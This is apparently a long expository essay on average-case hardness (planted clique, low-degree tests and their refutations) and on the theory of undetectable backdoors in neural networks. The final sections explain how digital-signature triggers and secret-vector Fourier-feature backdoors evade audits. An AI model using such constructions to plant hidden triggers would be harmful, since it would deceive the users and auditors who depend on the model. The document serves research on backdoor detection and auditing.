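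Exhaustive search takes too long to be practical. One method grows cliques a vertex at a time and stops if it reaches 22 vertices. To confirm that a null graph of 10,000 vertices has no clique of that size, it must visit about $2\times10^{20}$ small cliques, which takes some 7,000 years at a billion per second. In general, the search takes $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps. This running time is called quasi-polynomial, meaning that it grows faster than any fixed power of $n$ but far more slowly than exponential time.

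### Fast tests near the square root of n

The simplest way to find a large clique is to look for vertices with unusually many neighbours. Planting the clique gives each of its vertices about $k/2$ extra neighbours, and the standard deviation of a vertex's neighbour count is $\sqrt n/2$. With a clique of 300 planted among 10,000 vertices, the gain is three standard deviations. That is not quite enough to identify the clique, because a dozen or so ordinary vertices have as many neighbours by chance. Picking the vertices with the most neighbours works once $k$ exceeds a constant times $\sqrt{n\log n}$.

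Spectral tests remove the logarithm. They represent the graph as an $n\times n$ table, with $+1$ for an edge and $-1$ for a missing edge, and compute its largest eigenvalue, which measures how far the table can stretch a vector. For a null graph this is close to $2\sqrt n$, or 200 when $n=10{,}000$. A planted clique with $k>\sqrt n$ raises it to about $k+n/k$, so 300 planted vertices give 333. A clique smaller than $\sqrt n$ leaves it near $2\sqrt n$.

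Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov showed in 1998 that polynomial-time algorithms can find still smaller cliques, of size $\lambda\sqrt n$ for any fixed $\lambda$ below 1. Their method guesses a few vertices of the clique and keeps only their common neighbours. Each correct guess halves the rest of the graph and removes only one vertex from the clique, so $\lambda$ grows by a factor of about $\sqrt2$. With 50 vertices planted among 10,000, $\lambda$ is 0.5. Two correct guesses leave about 2,500 vertices, including 48 from the clique, which raises $\lambda$ to about 0.95. A random pair lies inside the clique about once in 41,000 tries, which is few enough to run. If the clique has only $n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$ vertices, the number of vertices to guess has to grow like $2\varepsilon\log_2 n$, and the running time becomes quasi-polynomial again.

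*Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, September 2026) gives a faster way to reach small $\lambda$, using signed counts of small patterns such as paths and trees. To compute a signed count, the algorithm multiplies the $\pm1$ entries along the edges of each copy of the pattern in the graph, then adds up the products. These products average zero in a null graph, but in a planted graph every copy that lies wholly inside the clique contributes $+1$.

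The strength of such a test depends on how many patterns it uses. Suppose it combines all patterns from some family with $v$ vertices, and the family has about $c^v\,v!$ labelled members. The total signal is then about $(ck)^v$ and the standard deviation of the noise about $(cn)^{v/2}$. Squaring their ratio gives

$$\left(c\,\frac{k^2}{n}\right)^{v}=(c\lambda^2)^v,$$

which grows with $v$ as soon as $\lambda>1/\sqrt c$. For trees $c$ is $e$, and the threshold is $0.61\sqrt n$, the same as that of a message-passing algorithm which Deshpande and Montanari published in 2015 and which had held the record for nearly linear time. Kunisky and Mao allow a richer family of tree-like graphs (those of treewidth at most 2), for which $c$ is about 9.07, and reach $0.332\sqrt n$.

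Their algorithm takes about $n^{\omega}$ steps, where $\omega$ is the exponent of matrix multiplication. The best upper bound on $\omega$ when they wrote was about 2.37, and they noted that $\omega=2$ would make the algorithm nearly linear in the size of the graph. According to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), OpenAI has since lowered the bound to 2.25 and proved that arithmetic circuits can do no better. $\omega=2$ could still hold only for Boolean circuits, which work on individual bits.

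The barrier is still on the order of $\sqrt n$, because 0.332 is a constant. But whether a single graph counts as "hard" depends on how its clique size is written. A 50-clique among 10,000 vertices can be written as half of $\sqrt n$, which belongs to a family that the new algorithm handles, or as about $n^{0.42}$, which belongs to a family that no known fast algorithm handles. The theorems concern what happens as $n$ grows, and Kunisky and Mao's proof assumes patterns with at most $\log n/(5\log\log n)$ vertices, a limit that does not reach two until $n$ passes $10^{15}$.

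### The low-degree advantage

Edge counts, triangle counts and signed pattern counts are all polynomials in the table's entries. This suggests asking how well any polynomial of limited degree can do. Take polynomials $f$ of degree at most $D$ whose average over null graphs is zero. The low-degree advantage is

$$A_D=\max_{f}\ \frac{\mathbb E_{\text{planted}}[f]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\text{null}}[f^2]}},$$

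the furthest that planting can shift such a polynomial, measured in its null standard deviations. (Some papers drop the zero-average condition. The constant polynomial then scores 1 on every problem, and the maximum becomes $\sqrt{1+A_D^2}$.) With no limit on the degree, the best $f$ is the likelihood ratio minus one, and $\tfrac12A_D$ is exactly the second-moment bound used above.

For planted clique the calculation is short. Let $S$ be a set of pairs of vertices, $\chi_S$ the product of their $\pm1$ entries and $v(S)$ the number of vertices that $S$ touches. Over null graphs these products are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Over planted graphs $\chi_S$ averages $(k/n)^{v(S)}$, which is roughly the probability that all its vertices landed in the clique. The best polynomial weights each product by that average, and so

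$$A_D^2=\sum_{1\le|S|\le D}\left(\frac kn\right)^{2v(S)}.$$

Single edges contribute $\binom n2(k/n)^4$, or about $k^4/2n^2$. Patterns on three vertices (two-edge paths and triangles) contribute about $\tfrac23k^6/n^3$, which is smaller by a factor of order $k^2/n$. If $k=n^{1/2-\alpha}$ for some fixed $\alpha>0$, that factor goes to zero, and for any fixed degree

$$A_D\approx\frac{k^2}{\sqrt2\,n}.$$

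This is just the shift in the edge count. With 50 vertices planted among 10,000, it is 0.18, close to the 0.17 in the table. At that size, though, the three-vertex patterns still add a third to $A_D^2$.

The limit on the degree matters because the number of 22-cliques is also a polynomial in the entries, of degree 231, and it separates the two distributions almost perfectly. Polynomials of degree up to order $\log n$ all fail to separate the distributions when $k$ is far below $\sqrt n$.

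Elimelech and Huleihel worked out which other hidden subgraphs have a hard range. When the edge probabilities stay fixed as $n$ grows, this depends on the hidden graph's number of edges, its maximum degree, and the density of its densest part, measured in edges per vertex. Low-degree tests fail if the number of edges and the square of the maximum degree are both far below $n$. Exhaustive search can beat them only if the density is at least of order $\log n$. A clique easily meets that condition. A path has less than one edge per vertex, and a random graph with nothing planted already contains many long paths. A planted path therefore has no hard range, because no test can detect it where fast tests fail.

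### Other evidence that the problem is hard

Nobody has proved that every fast test fails on planted clique, and such a proof would also settle whether P equals NP. Researchers have proved only that particular kinds of algorithm fail, and some of these proofs are stronger evidence than others that no fast test exists.

The oldest evidence concerns Metropolis dynamics, a random walk that adds or removes one vertex at a time and favours larger cliques. Jerrum showed in 1992 that this walk can fail to find the planted clique. His result is weak evidence on its own, because the walk also fails on cliques of order $\sqrt n$, which spectral methods can find. Kunisky and Mao point to a modified walk and a form of gradient descent that do find cliques of that size.

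Statistical query algorithms, which use only averages over the data, also fail for clique sizes below $\sqrt n$. They are defined for independent samples, but a graph is a single object. The theorem therefore covers a version of the problem with two groups of vertices, where each sample lists the neighbours that one vertex in the first group has in the second.

The sum-of-squares hierarchy is the most powerful family on the list. It is a sequence of increasingly large convex programs that, in effect, search for a proof that the graph has no big clique. The program at level $d$ takes time $n^{O(d)}$ and fails on cliques up to size $n^{1/2-c\sqrt{d/\log n}}$ for some constant $c$. For fixed $d$, this bound is smaller than $\sqrt n$ by a factor that grows more slowly than any power of $n$. Kunisky and Mao observe that the bound leaves a narrow range of clique sizes just below $\sqrt n$ uncovered.

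One supporting argument from worst-case complexity no longer holds. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, the claim that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time, implied that finding a $k$-clique in an arbitrary graph takes time of about $n^k$, up to a constant factor in the exponent. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) cautions that the hypothesis's consequences may still be true, and that the new algorithm applies to $k$-SAT, not to NP problems in general. The planted clique conjecture never depended on the hypothesis. As of November 2026, Ghosal and colleagues still knew of no polynomial-time test for cliques of size $o(\sqrt n)$, meaning cliques that shrink relative to $\sqrt n$ as $n$ grows. They were confident enough in the conjecture to base a public-key encryption scheme on it, together with a second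 assumption about noisy linear equations.

### No fast test beats the low-degree advantage

As usually stated, the planted clique hypothesis does not rule out a fast test that is right noticeably more often than chance. In *On optimal distinguishers for Planted Clique*, Nagda and Raghavendra (2025) take the hypothesis to mean that for $k=n^{1/2-\alpha}$ and large $n$, no polynomial-time test has an advantage above 1/8. (They write 1/4 because they define advantage as twice the usual quantity.)

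Hirahara and Shimizu had already shown that the modest statement implies a much stronger one, in which the advantage is at most $k^2/n$ times an arbitrarily small power of $n$. They also proved that a fast detector would yield a fast way to find the clique, so for this problem detection and recovery are hard or easy together. Nagda and Raghavendra removed the leftover power of $n$. If the hypothesis holds, the advantage of every polynomial-time test is at most $\tfrac12A_D$ for a large enough constant $D$, up to a factor that tends to 1. A refinement of the proof brings the limit down to

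$$\frac{k^2}{2\sqrt\pi\,n}.$$

Checking whether more than half of all pairs share an edge achieves this to leading order. The refined limit is about 20% lower than $\tfrac12A_D$ because a test must output yes or no, and reducing the edge count to one of those two answers loses some information.

Their argument turns a fast test that slightly beats the low-degree advantage on cliques of size $n^{1/2-\beta}$ into one that breaks the hypothesis. They start with a graph that may hide a larger clique, of size $n^{1/2-\alpha}$ with $\alpha<\beta$. They keep each vertex with probability $p=n^{\alpha-\beta}$ and toss a new coin for every pair unless both its vertices were kept. A null graph stays null, and a planted graph becomes one with a clique of the smaller size, where the test beats the low-degree advantage.

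Averaging the test's answers over many such reshuffles leaves the average over planted graphs unchanged but shrinks the random variation. The part of the variation that comes from a pattern on $v$ vertices shrinks by a factor $p^v$. Before averaging, Nagda and Raghavendra subtract whatever part of the test is a low-degree polynomial. Some signal remains because the test beats every such polynomial, and all the remaining noise comes from patterns with many vertices, so averaging removes almost all of it. The result is a fast test with a constant advantage on the bigger clique, which contradicts the hypothesis.

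The theorem shows that the low-degree method's prediction here, including the constant, follows from the hypothesis. This matters because the method is otherwise a heuristic with known counterexamples.

An advantage of order $k^2/n$ is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense, which requires it to shrink faster than $1/n^d$ for every $d$. With $n=10^{10}$ and $k=n^{0.4}=10{,}000$, counting edges has an advantage of 0.0028, which is nearly worthless for judging one graph. But someone who received 180,000 graphs from the same source could add up the edge counts and see a shift of three standard deviations. Similarly, a planter who used one method on many models could be detected from the models taken together, even if no single model were enough to detect the planting.

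A hidden clique need not leave a surplus of edges. Nagda and Raghavendra also prove that other planted distributions are far harder to detect. They discard a small fraction of planted graphs, chosen so that the signed counts of small patterns in the remaining graphs average almost exactly what they do in null graphs, and then add a little noise. The graphs still contain cliques of size at least $n^{1/2-\alpha}$. If the planted clique hypothesis holds, then for any constant $D$ there is such a distribution on which every polynomial-time test has an advantage below $n^{-D}$.

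### Sparse PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the directions in which data vary most. In sparse PCA the direction involves only a few of the coordinates. The detection problem gives the inspector $N$ samples, each a list of $d$ numbers, and asks which of two distributions they came from:

$$\text{null: } \mathcal N(0,I)\qquad\text{planted: } \mathcal N(0,\,I+\theta vv^{\top}).$$

Under the null hypothesis, the coordinates are independent draws from the standard normal distribution. When a signal is planted, the variance is $1+\theta$ along a secret direction $v$ and 1 in every direction perpendicular to it. The vector $v$ has only $s$ nonzero entries, each $\pm1/\sqrt s$.

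Suppose there are a million samples, each with a million coordinates, and $s=100$ and $\theta=0.1$. Anyone who knew $v$ could measure the variance along it and find 1.1, which is 71 standard errors above 1. There are about $10^{472}$ possible directions, but chance alone would not push any of them past 50 standard errors, so an exhaustive search would find $v$. Checking one coordinate at a time would not reveal $v$, because each of the 100 relevant coordinates has variance 1.001, a shift of only 0.7 standard errors, and there are a million to check. The correlations between the relevant coordinates are each shifted by about one standard error. They form a 100-by-100 block of faint signal in a million-by-million table of noise, much like a clique in a graph.

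Wein gives the ranges of $\theta$ for recovering $v$ when $N$ is proportional to $d$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Recovery is impossible when $\theta$ is below $\sqrt{s/d}$. Fast algorithms exist when $\theta$ is above 1 or above $s/\sqrt d$, and nobody knows of one that works between these limits. He credits Berthet and Rigollet with first identifying this tradeoff, in 2013.

They derived the hardness from that of planted clique by a reduction, a fast procedure that converts graphs into samples. A simplified version starts with a graph with $2n$ vertices that may contain a clique of size $2k$. It splits the vertices at random into two halves, so that about $k$ clique vertices fall in each. The pairs that cross between the halves form an $n\times n$ table of $\pm1$ entries. The reduction then multiplies each row by a random sign and treats it as one sample with $n$ coordinates.

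If the graph was null, the coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. If it had a planted clique, a fraction $k/n$ of the rows belong to clique vertices, and in those rows the $k$ clique columns all have the same sign. Any two clique columns therefore have covariance $k/n$, and the covariance matrix is close to $I+\theta vv^{\top}$ with $s=k$ and

$$\theta\approx k\cdot\frac kn=\frac{k^2}{n}.$$

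A fast sparse PCA test that worked on these samples would detect the clique. If the planted clique hypothesis is true, no such test exists for $k$ well below $\sqrt n$. In that range, $k^2/n$ is below $k/\sqrt n$, the level at which fast algorithms begin to work.

The samples in this version are strings of signs rather than Gaussian, so the argument only rules out tests that still work on signs. Later reductions produce Gaussian samples and cover more of the hard range. Goldwasser and colleagues base the secrecy of one of their backdoors on the hardness of sparse PCA.

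## Why the failure of known tests does not prove that none exists

Much of the evidence that planted clique is hard consists of proofs that particular families of tests fail on it. The same families also fail on planted parity constraints, which ordinary algebra solves almost instantly.

### Parity constraints

A parity constraint fixes whether the sum of some unknown bits is even (0) or odd (1). Here are four constraints on six bits:

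$$\begin{aligned}x_1+x_2+x_3&=b_1, & x_1+x_4+x_5&=b_2,\\ x_2+x_4+x_6&=b_3, & x_3+x_5+x_6&=b_4.\end{aligned}$$

Under the null distribution, the four bits on the right are coin tosses. To plant a solution, someone picks the $x$'s at random and computes the $b$'s from them. For example, choosing 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 for the $x$'s gives 0, 0, 1, 1 for the $b$'s. Any three of the $b$'s are perfectly random, so a test that uses three or fewer has zero advantage. But every unknown appears in two constraints, so adding all four constraints cancels the unknowns and leaves $b_1+b_2+b_3+b_4=0$. Planted systems always pass this check and null systems pass it half the time, so its advantage is 0.5.

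In large systems, the smallest set of equations that cancels in this way can be very large. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for random equations, the low-degree advantage (the best that a polynomial of limited degree can do) is zero even when the degree is proportional to the number of unknowns. Gaussian elimination doesn't need a small set. It uses one equation to remove one unknown from all the others, then repeats this until some equations contain no unknowns. With 1,000 unknowns and 1,020 equations, at least 20 such equations remain. In a planted system they all reduce to $0=0$, while this happens in a null system at most once in a million times. The calculation takes about a billion single-bit operations, which is under a second on a laptop.

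A little noise changes this completely. Suppose the planter flips each $b$ with probability $\eta$. A sum of $t$ equations that cancels the unknowns then comes out even with probability

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12(1-2\eta)^t.$$

At $\eta=10\%$, the four-equation check above still holds in 70% of planted systems. But elimination on 1,000 unknowns typically adds up about 500 equations at a time, and the probability that a check with $t=500$ holds is only about $2\times10^{-49}$ above one half.

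The inspector could instead pick 1,000 equations, solve them as if they were all correct, and check the answer on the rest. At 1% noise, this works about once in 23,000 tries, which is practical. At 10% noise, it works about once in $10^{46}$ tries. Given 4,000 equations at 10% noise, the planted solution violates about 400 of them, while the best assignment for a null system violates about 850. An exhaustive search would therefore separate planted systems from null ones almost perfectly, but checking $2^{1000}$ assignments is infeasible. Cryptographers conjecture that this problem, called learning parity with noise, is hard.

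### Hidden directions

Lattice reduction, a method for finding short vectors in a regular grid of points, is another exception. Suppose an inspector receives points in $d$ dimensions. The points are standard normal in every direction unless something has been planted, in which case every point sits at exactly $+1$ or $-1$ along one secret direction $v$. Low-degree and statistical-query calculations suggest that a fast test needs about $d^2$ points. But in 2022, Zadik, Song, Wein and Bruna showed that $d+1$ points are enough with lattice reduction, and Diakonikolas and Kane used the method on a wider class of such problems.

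The idea is simple. Any $d+1$ points in $d$ dimensions satisfy some linear relation, with coefficients $c_1,\dots,c_{d+1}$ that the inspector can calculate. The same relation holds for the positions along $v$, so

$$c_1s_1+c_2s_2+\dots+c_{d+1}s_{d+1}=0,$$

where each $s_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The inspector only has to find signs that make the coefficients cancel. The points $(0.2,\,1.1)$, $(-1.56,\,-0.08)$ and $(1.16,\,0.38)$, for instance, have coefficients $-0.5$, $1.2$ and $1.7$. The signs $+,-,+$ give $-0.5-1.2+1.7=0$, and only the opposite signs do as well. Knowing the signs, the inspector can solve for $v$.

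With 101 points in 100 dimensions, there are $2^{100}$ possible patterns of signs, counting each pattern and its opposite as one. Lattice reduction finds the right pattern in polynomial time if the coordinates are accurate to enough digits. But with so many patterns, some bring the sum within about $10^{-30}$ of zero by chance, so even a tiny error in the coordinates can hide the right one. Buhai and colleagues call both lattice reduction and Gaussian elimination brittle because they fail under a vanishing amount of random noise.

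### The low-degree conjecture

Low-degree tests are much less brittle because they rely on short patterns. Replacing each entry of the data with a fresh random one with probability $\varepsilon$ multiplies the signal in a pattern of $d$ entries by $(1-\varepsilon)^d$, so short patterns mostly survive and long ones disappear. It was therefore reasonable to hope that, once the data are noisy, low-degree polynomials can detect everything that a fast test can.

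Samuel Hopkins made this precise in his 2018 thesis. For graphs, his conjecture has these conditions:

- Under the null distribution, a fair coin decides whether each pair of vertices shares an edge.
- Relabelling the vertices leaves the planted distribution unchanged.
- The low-degree advantage stays bounded up to some degree $D\ge(\log n)^{1+c}$, where $c>0$ is fixed.
- Before the inspector sees a planted graph, noise resamples each edge with a fixed probability $\varepsilon$.

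The conjecture was that, under certain conditions, no polynomial-time test can be right almost every time on both kinds of graph. Planted clique meets those conditions when the clique is well below $\sqrt n$.

The noise is there to exclude elimination and lattice reduction, and the symmetry is there to exclude error-correcting codes. Holmgren and Wein used such codes in 2021 to build a counterexample that lacks the symmetry. A code is a set of long strings (codewords) chosen so that a decoder can repair a damaged one. In a suitable code, every small group of bits in a random codeword is uniform, so low-degree tests cannot distinguish the codeword from a random string. A decoder can, even if the codeword is slightly damaged, because it is still close to the code, while a random string is almost certainly far from it. Decoders generally need to know which bit is which, and relabelling the bits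 was supposed to remove that information.

### Two refutations

Hopkins also proposed a stronger version, which says that if tests up to a higher degree $D$ fail, any successful test must take about $n^D$ time. Buhai and colleagues refuted it in May 2025 with a planted distribution that hides a secret polynomial over a finite field in the edges of a graph. About $\log n$ rows of the graph's table of edges hold a list of points and the polynomial's values at them. Relabelling hides which rows these are, so the test tries every ordered choice of that many rows, and for each it runs a decoder that lists all the polynomials agreeing with enough of the values. This takes $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps. The conjecture had predicted a running time exponential in nearly $n^{1-O(\varepsilon)}$, because the low-degree advantage is exactly zero up to that degree.

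A quasi-polynomial test is too slow to contradict the polynomial-time version of the conjecture, but Mao refuted that version too in July 2026, in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*. In Mao's planted graphs, any set of up to about $(\log n)^{r-1}$ edges behaves exactly like coin tosses, for whatever fixed $r\ge3$ the planter chooses. A test can still recognise these graphs after noise is added, in time proportional to the size of the graph.

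To make such a graph, the planter gives each vertex a hidden label, a string of $m$ bits with $m$ proportional to $\log n$. The planter then applies polynomials of degree up to $r$ to the label of vertex $i$ to get a longer string $v_i$. Whether vertices $i$ and $j$ share an edge depends on the value of $B(v_i,v_j)$, where $B$ is a secret random rule that is linear in each string separately. Mao chooses the labels so that no small set of the longer strings adds up to zero, which is why small sets of edges look perfectly random.

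The test picks a few vertices as anchors and records their edges to a larger group of other vertices in a matrix, with one row per anchor and one column per other vertex. It then adds the products of up to $s$ rows as new rows and computes the matrix's rank, which is the size of the largest set of columns in which none is a sum of others. In a planted graph, each original row is a polynomial of degree at most $r$ in the column's hidden label, so each product has degree at most $rs$. This limits the rank, because only a limited number of polynomials of degree at most $rs$ can be independent.

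A small example shows the effect, although the theorem needs $r\ge3$ and large $n$. The example has 8-bit labels, rows of degree 2, 20 anchors and 200 other vertices. The original 20 rows are usually independent in both planted and null graphs, so their rank doesn't distinguish the two. Adding the products of pairs of rows and a row of 1s gives 211 rows. Their rank is usually 200, the number of columns, in a null graph, but at most 163 in a planted graph, because there are only 163 independent polynomials of degree 4 or less in 8 bits.

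Noise does not defeat the test, because each column has only 20 original entries. If noise resamples 0.5% of the entries, about 181 of the 200 columns will have no resampled entries. That is more than 163, so those columns must still be linearly dependent. The test does not require the labels, the rule $B$ or a list of the damaged columns, but whoever runs it must know to multiply rows together.

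The conditions on the null distribution also matter. Buhai and colleagues constructed two distributions of random matrices whose entries are not independent even under the null. Low-degree polynomials again fail to distinguish the two, but a test based on the largest eigenvalue, one of the most common matrix statistics, succeeds despite noise.

Noisy parity constraints have had a similar setback. Researchers had long suspected that these constraints are hard whenever the system is expanding, which means that every small set of equations involves many different unknowns. Expansion guarantees that no small set of equations cancels, so both low-degree tests and the sum-of-squares programs fail. In *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller*, Błasiok, Lou and colleagues (2026) constructed expanding systems that a fast algorithm can recognise even when a third of the equations are wrong. Their systems also contain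 a hidden code. The public-key scheme that Ghosal and colleagues built on planted clique also relies on the assumption that certain expanding systems are hard. The counterexample does not apply to those systems, whose equations use a larger number system than bits, but Błasiok and colleagues regard it as a reason for caution.

### What the low-degree method does prove

A low-degree calculation compares averages, so it doesn't even rule out every test based on low-degree polynomials. A polynomial could have the same average on planted and null graphs but a much wider spread on one of them. Hsieh, Kane and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic*, began to work out what these calculations do imply.

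Their strongest result concerns strings of bits whose distribution stays the same however the bits are reordered. If low-degree tests fail on such strings up to a degree of order $\log n$, then every test fails once noise is added, however much computation it uses. For example, suppose the planted strings are the 1,000-bit strings with an even number of ones. Any 999 of the bits are uniform, but counting the ones gives an advantage of 0.5. If noise resamples 1% of the bits, that advantage falls to about 0.00002. The proof relies on the fact that only the number of ones in such a string can carry information.

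Graphs have much more room for hidden structure, since relabelling vertices is a far weaker symmetry than reordering all the edges. For symmetric matrices of normally distributed entries, Hsieh and colleagues show that the signed count of any one fixed pattern has nearly the same distribution in both cases after noise is added. To cover spectral tests, their proof would have to handle patterns with about $\log n$ vertices, which it cannot yet do.

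Chen and Li (2026), in *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection*, study a fixed graph hidden in a random graph whose average degree $c$ stays constant as the number of vertices $n$ grows. They prove that if $c\le1$ and low-degree polynomial tests fail up to a degree that grows faster than $\log n$, then no test of any kind works after noise is added. For $c>1$, their proof also requires the hidden graph to be fairly tree-like. Some such restriction is unavoidable, because they also found hidden graphs that defeat polynomial tests up to degree $(\log n)^2$ but remain statistically detectable after noise is added.

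Neither theorem can be extended to planted clique, because both conclude that no test works at all, and exhaustive search works throughout planted clique's hard range. When the evidence exists but is hard to find, a low-degree bound can at best show that *fast* tests fail, and nobody has proved in general that it does.

### Why planted clique is still standing

The refutations show that low-degree failure does not always imply hardness. They don't provide a fast test for planted clique, and the theorem that low-degree polynomials fail on it still holds. The planted clique conjecture is also older than the low-degree method and was never derived from it. Nagda and Raghavendra instead derived the method's prediction from the conjecture.

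Planted clique also seems to lack the algebraic structure that the counterexamples have. Their designers started with a code that has a fast decoder and then disguised it. A planted clique is just a set of vertices with every edge between them filled in, and nobody has found any algebra in it for a decoder to use. I would not claim that none exists, since nobody had noticed any in expanding systems either until Błasiok and colleagues built systems that have it.

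The remaining support comes from experience. Wein notes that decades of effort have produced no fast algorithm for cliques much smaller than $\sqrt n$. Chen and Li list planted clique and sparse PCA among the problems whose thresholds the low-degree method predicted correctly, but "correctly" means that the prediction matches the best known algorithms. *Strong Refutation of Random Ordering CSPs*, from July 2026, still bases its hardness results on a generalised low-degree conjecture, which it treats as a heuristic, and acknowledges that one version of the conjecture is false.

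### Hardness assumptions in December 2026

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not settle planted clique, which exhaustive search already solves in far less than exponential time.

Lattice problems have changed more. Much of modern cryptography, including some theorems about undetectable backdoors, relies on learning with errors. This problem resembles noisy parity but uses a modulus larger than 2 and small errors instead of flipped bits. The unstructured version uses independent random numbers as the coefficients of its equations. Structured versions generate many equations from one short list of numbers, which makes keys smaller and encryption faster but gives an attacker a pattern to exploit.

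On November 30, 2026, Anthropic released papers, produced with unreleased Claude models, that describe such an attack, a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices. It runs in time $n^{O(\log n)}$, where $n$ is the size of each structured block and the number of blocks is fixed. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic said the findings made it somewhat less confident in the mathematics behind two US encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, though it still ranks them among the strongest public-key algorithms. Three other papers in the release strengthened the case for unstructured lattices.

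Anthropic had sent drafts to outside cryptographers two weeks earlier. Several of them belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), whose *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared the same day. It estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of the two standards would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, many more than older attacks that are already impractical. The standards keep $n$ at 256 and gain security by adding blocks, and the number of operations the new algorithm needs rises steeply with the number of blocks. CIRG nevertheless expects improvements soon. It also counts Anthropic's failure to find better attacks on unstructured lattices as meaningful evidence that they are secure.

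In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) recalls asking why the standards did not use a less structured problem, even though it would require larger keys. Before the papers came out, he wrote that the structured problems could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. In a later update, which Tsai (2026) reproduces in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, he says more cautiously that the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the overhead of adding blocks.

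Another line of attack on structured lattices needs no quantum computer. It builds on the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and takes slightly less than exponential time. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) works out one version for secrets made of bits, but it would overtake existing methods only at astronomical problem sizes.

The public record may be incomplete. Zvi (2026) reports in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that OpenAI and Anthropic both have unpublished cryptographic findings besides those in the lattice papers.

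### What a passed test is worth to an auditor

An auditor who runs twenty detection methods on a model and finds nothing has evidence only against triggers planted in ways those methods can detect. Suppose 10% of models contain a planted trigger, and the tests catch 90% of the planted models while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones. A pass then lowers the probability of planting from 10% to 1.2%. But if half of all planters use a method the tests cannot detect, so that their models pass as often as clean ones, a pass lowers it only to 5.8%. The auditor can measure the detection and false-positive rates on test models, but nobody can measure the share of planters who use an unknown method.

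Running more tests of the same kind does not help with this. An auditor could count triangles, paths and every other small pattern in Mao's graphs and still have an advantage of zero, while one test of a different kind would succeed because it fits the way the planter built the graph. Using varied tests is therefore more useful than running many similar ones, and a guess about how someone might have planted a trigger can be more useful than either.

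Expert review can also miss weaknesses. HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, had passed two rounds of review over two years before Anthropic used an AI model to halve its effective key strength in 60 hours. Someone who plants a trigger can't be sure it will stay hidden, because an auditor who keeps a copy of the weights can test them again whenever someone invents a new method. CIRG asks AI companies that study cryptographic systems to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. If a model audit reported the same details, later readers could judge how much weight to give a clean result.

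## What has been proved about undetectable backdoors in neural networks

Researchers have proved that, for a few kinds of neural network, an audit of the finished model cannot reliably reveal a backdoor, or would take infeasibly long to do so. Goldwasser and colleagues published the first such proofs in 2022. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extended them to many more models, but only by assuming that honest developers scramble their networks before releasing them. In July 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues proved that for one kind of network even unlimited computing time would not let an audit reliably reveal a backdoor.

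### The definition

Goldwasser and colleagues describe a bank that pays a supplier to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest supplier keeps a secret key that lets anyone who has it reverse the classifier's decision by making a small change to an application, for instance to the last digits of the loan amount.

The backdoor is undetectable if no fast test has more than a negligible advantage in distinguishing this classifier from one that an honest supplier trained with the agreed algorithm. "Negligible" has its cryptographic meaning, where $n$ is a number the planter can raise for more security, usually by using a longer key.

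This definition depends on the agreed algorithm. A network that contains cryptographic machinery may be undetectable among networks that all contain it, but stand out among ordinary ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues also ask whether someone who has seen many triggered inputs can make new ones. They call a backdoor non-replicable if seeing those inputs doesn't help. A backdoor can be undetectable without being non-replicable, and vice versa.

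### Any model, if the inspector sees only outputs

In their black-box theorem, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, every training algorithm has a backdoored counterpart that is both black-box undetectable and non-replicable. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and their existence is about the weakest assumption in cryptography.

The proof uses digital signatures. The holder of a private key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, but no fast algorithm can forge one. The backdoored model treats part of its input as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the key's owner chose. Otherwise, as on practically every input, it answers exactly as the original model would. To see any difference, a tester would have to forge a signature. Old signatures don't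 help anyone forge new ones, so the backdoor is also non-replicable.

An inspector who can read the weights may well notice the signature check. The inspector would then know that the model has a backdoor but still could not produce an input that triggers it.

The theorem also limits what black-box tests can certify. Suppose a training algorithm guaranteed that no small change to an input could alter the model's answer. A backdoored version of that algorithm would produce models in which every input has a small change that alters the answer, and no fast black-box test could distinguish these models from the robust ones.

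Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a client who trains a backdoored model a little further can fail completely to break the backdoor. Every network has an equivalent one, larger by a constant factor, that gradient descent leaves unchanged. They leave open whether their white-box backdoors could survive further training.

### Random Fourier features

White-box undetectability is easiest to achieve where the honest weights are random numbers that training never touches, as in a classifier built on random Fourier features. It computes

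$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big).$$

Each $g_i$ is a vector of independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ is its dot product with the input $x$. Each $b_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the $w_i$.

In Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoored version, only the distribution of the $g_i$ changes. The planter has a secret vector $k$ for which every $\langle g_i,k\rangle$ is very close to a half-integer, such as 3.5 or −12.5. Adding $k$ to an input therefore shifts every cosine by an odd number of half-turns, which reverses its sign. The sum then changes sign too, which flips the answer.

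#### Continuous learning with errors

The secrecy of $k$ rests on a problem called continuous learning with errors. A solver receives many pairs $(y,z)$, where $y$ is a list of standard normal numbers, and has to decide where the $z$'s come from. Under the null distribution, each $z$ is a uniformly random number between 0 and 1. Under the planted distribution,

$$z=\gamma\langle y,s\rangle+e \pmod 1.$$

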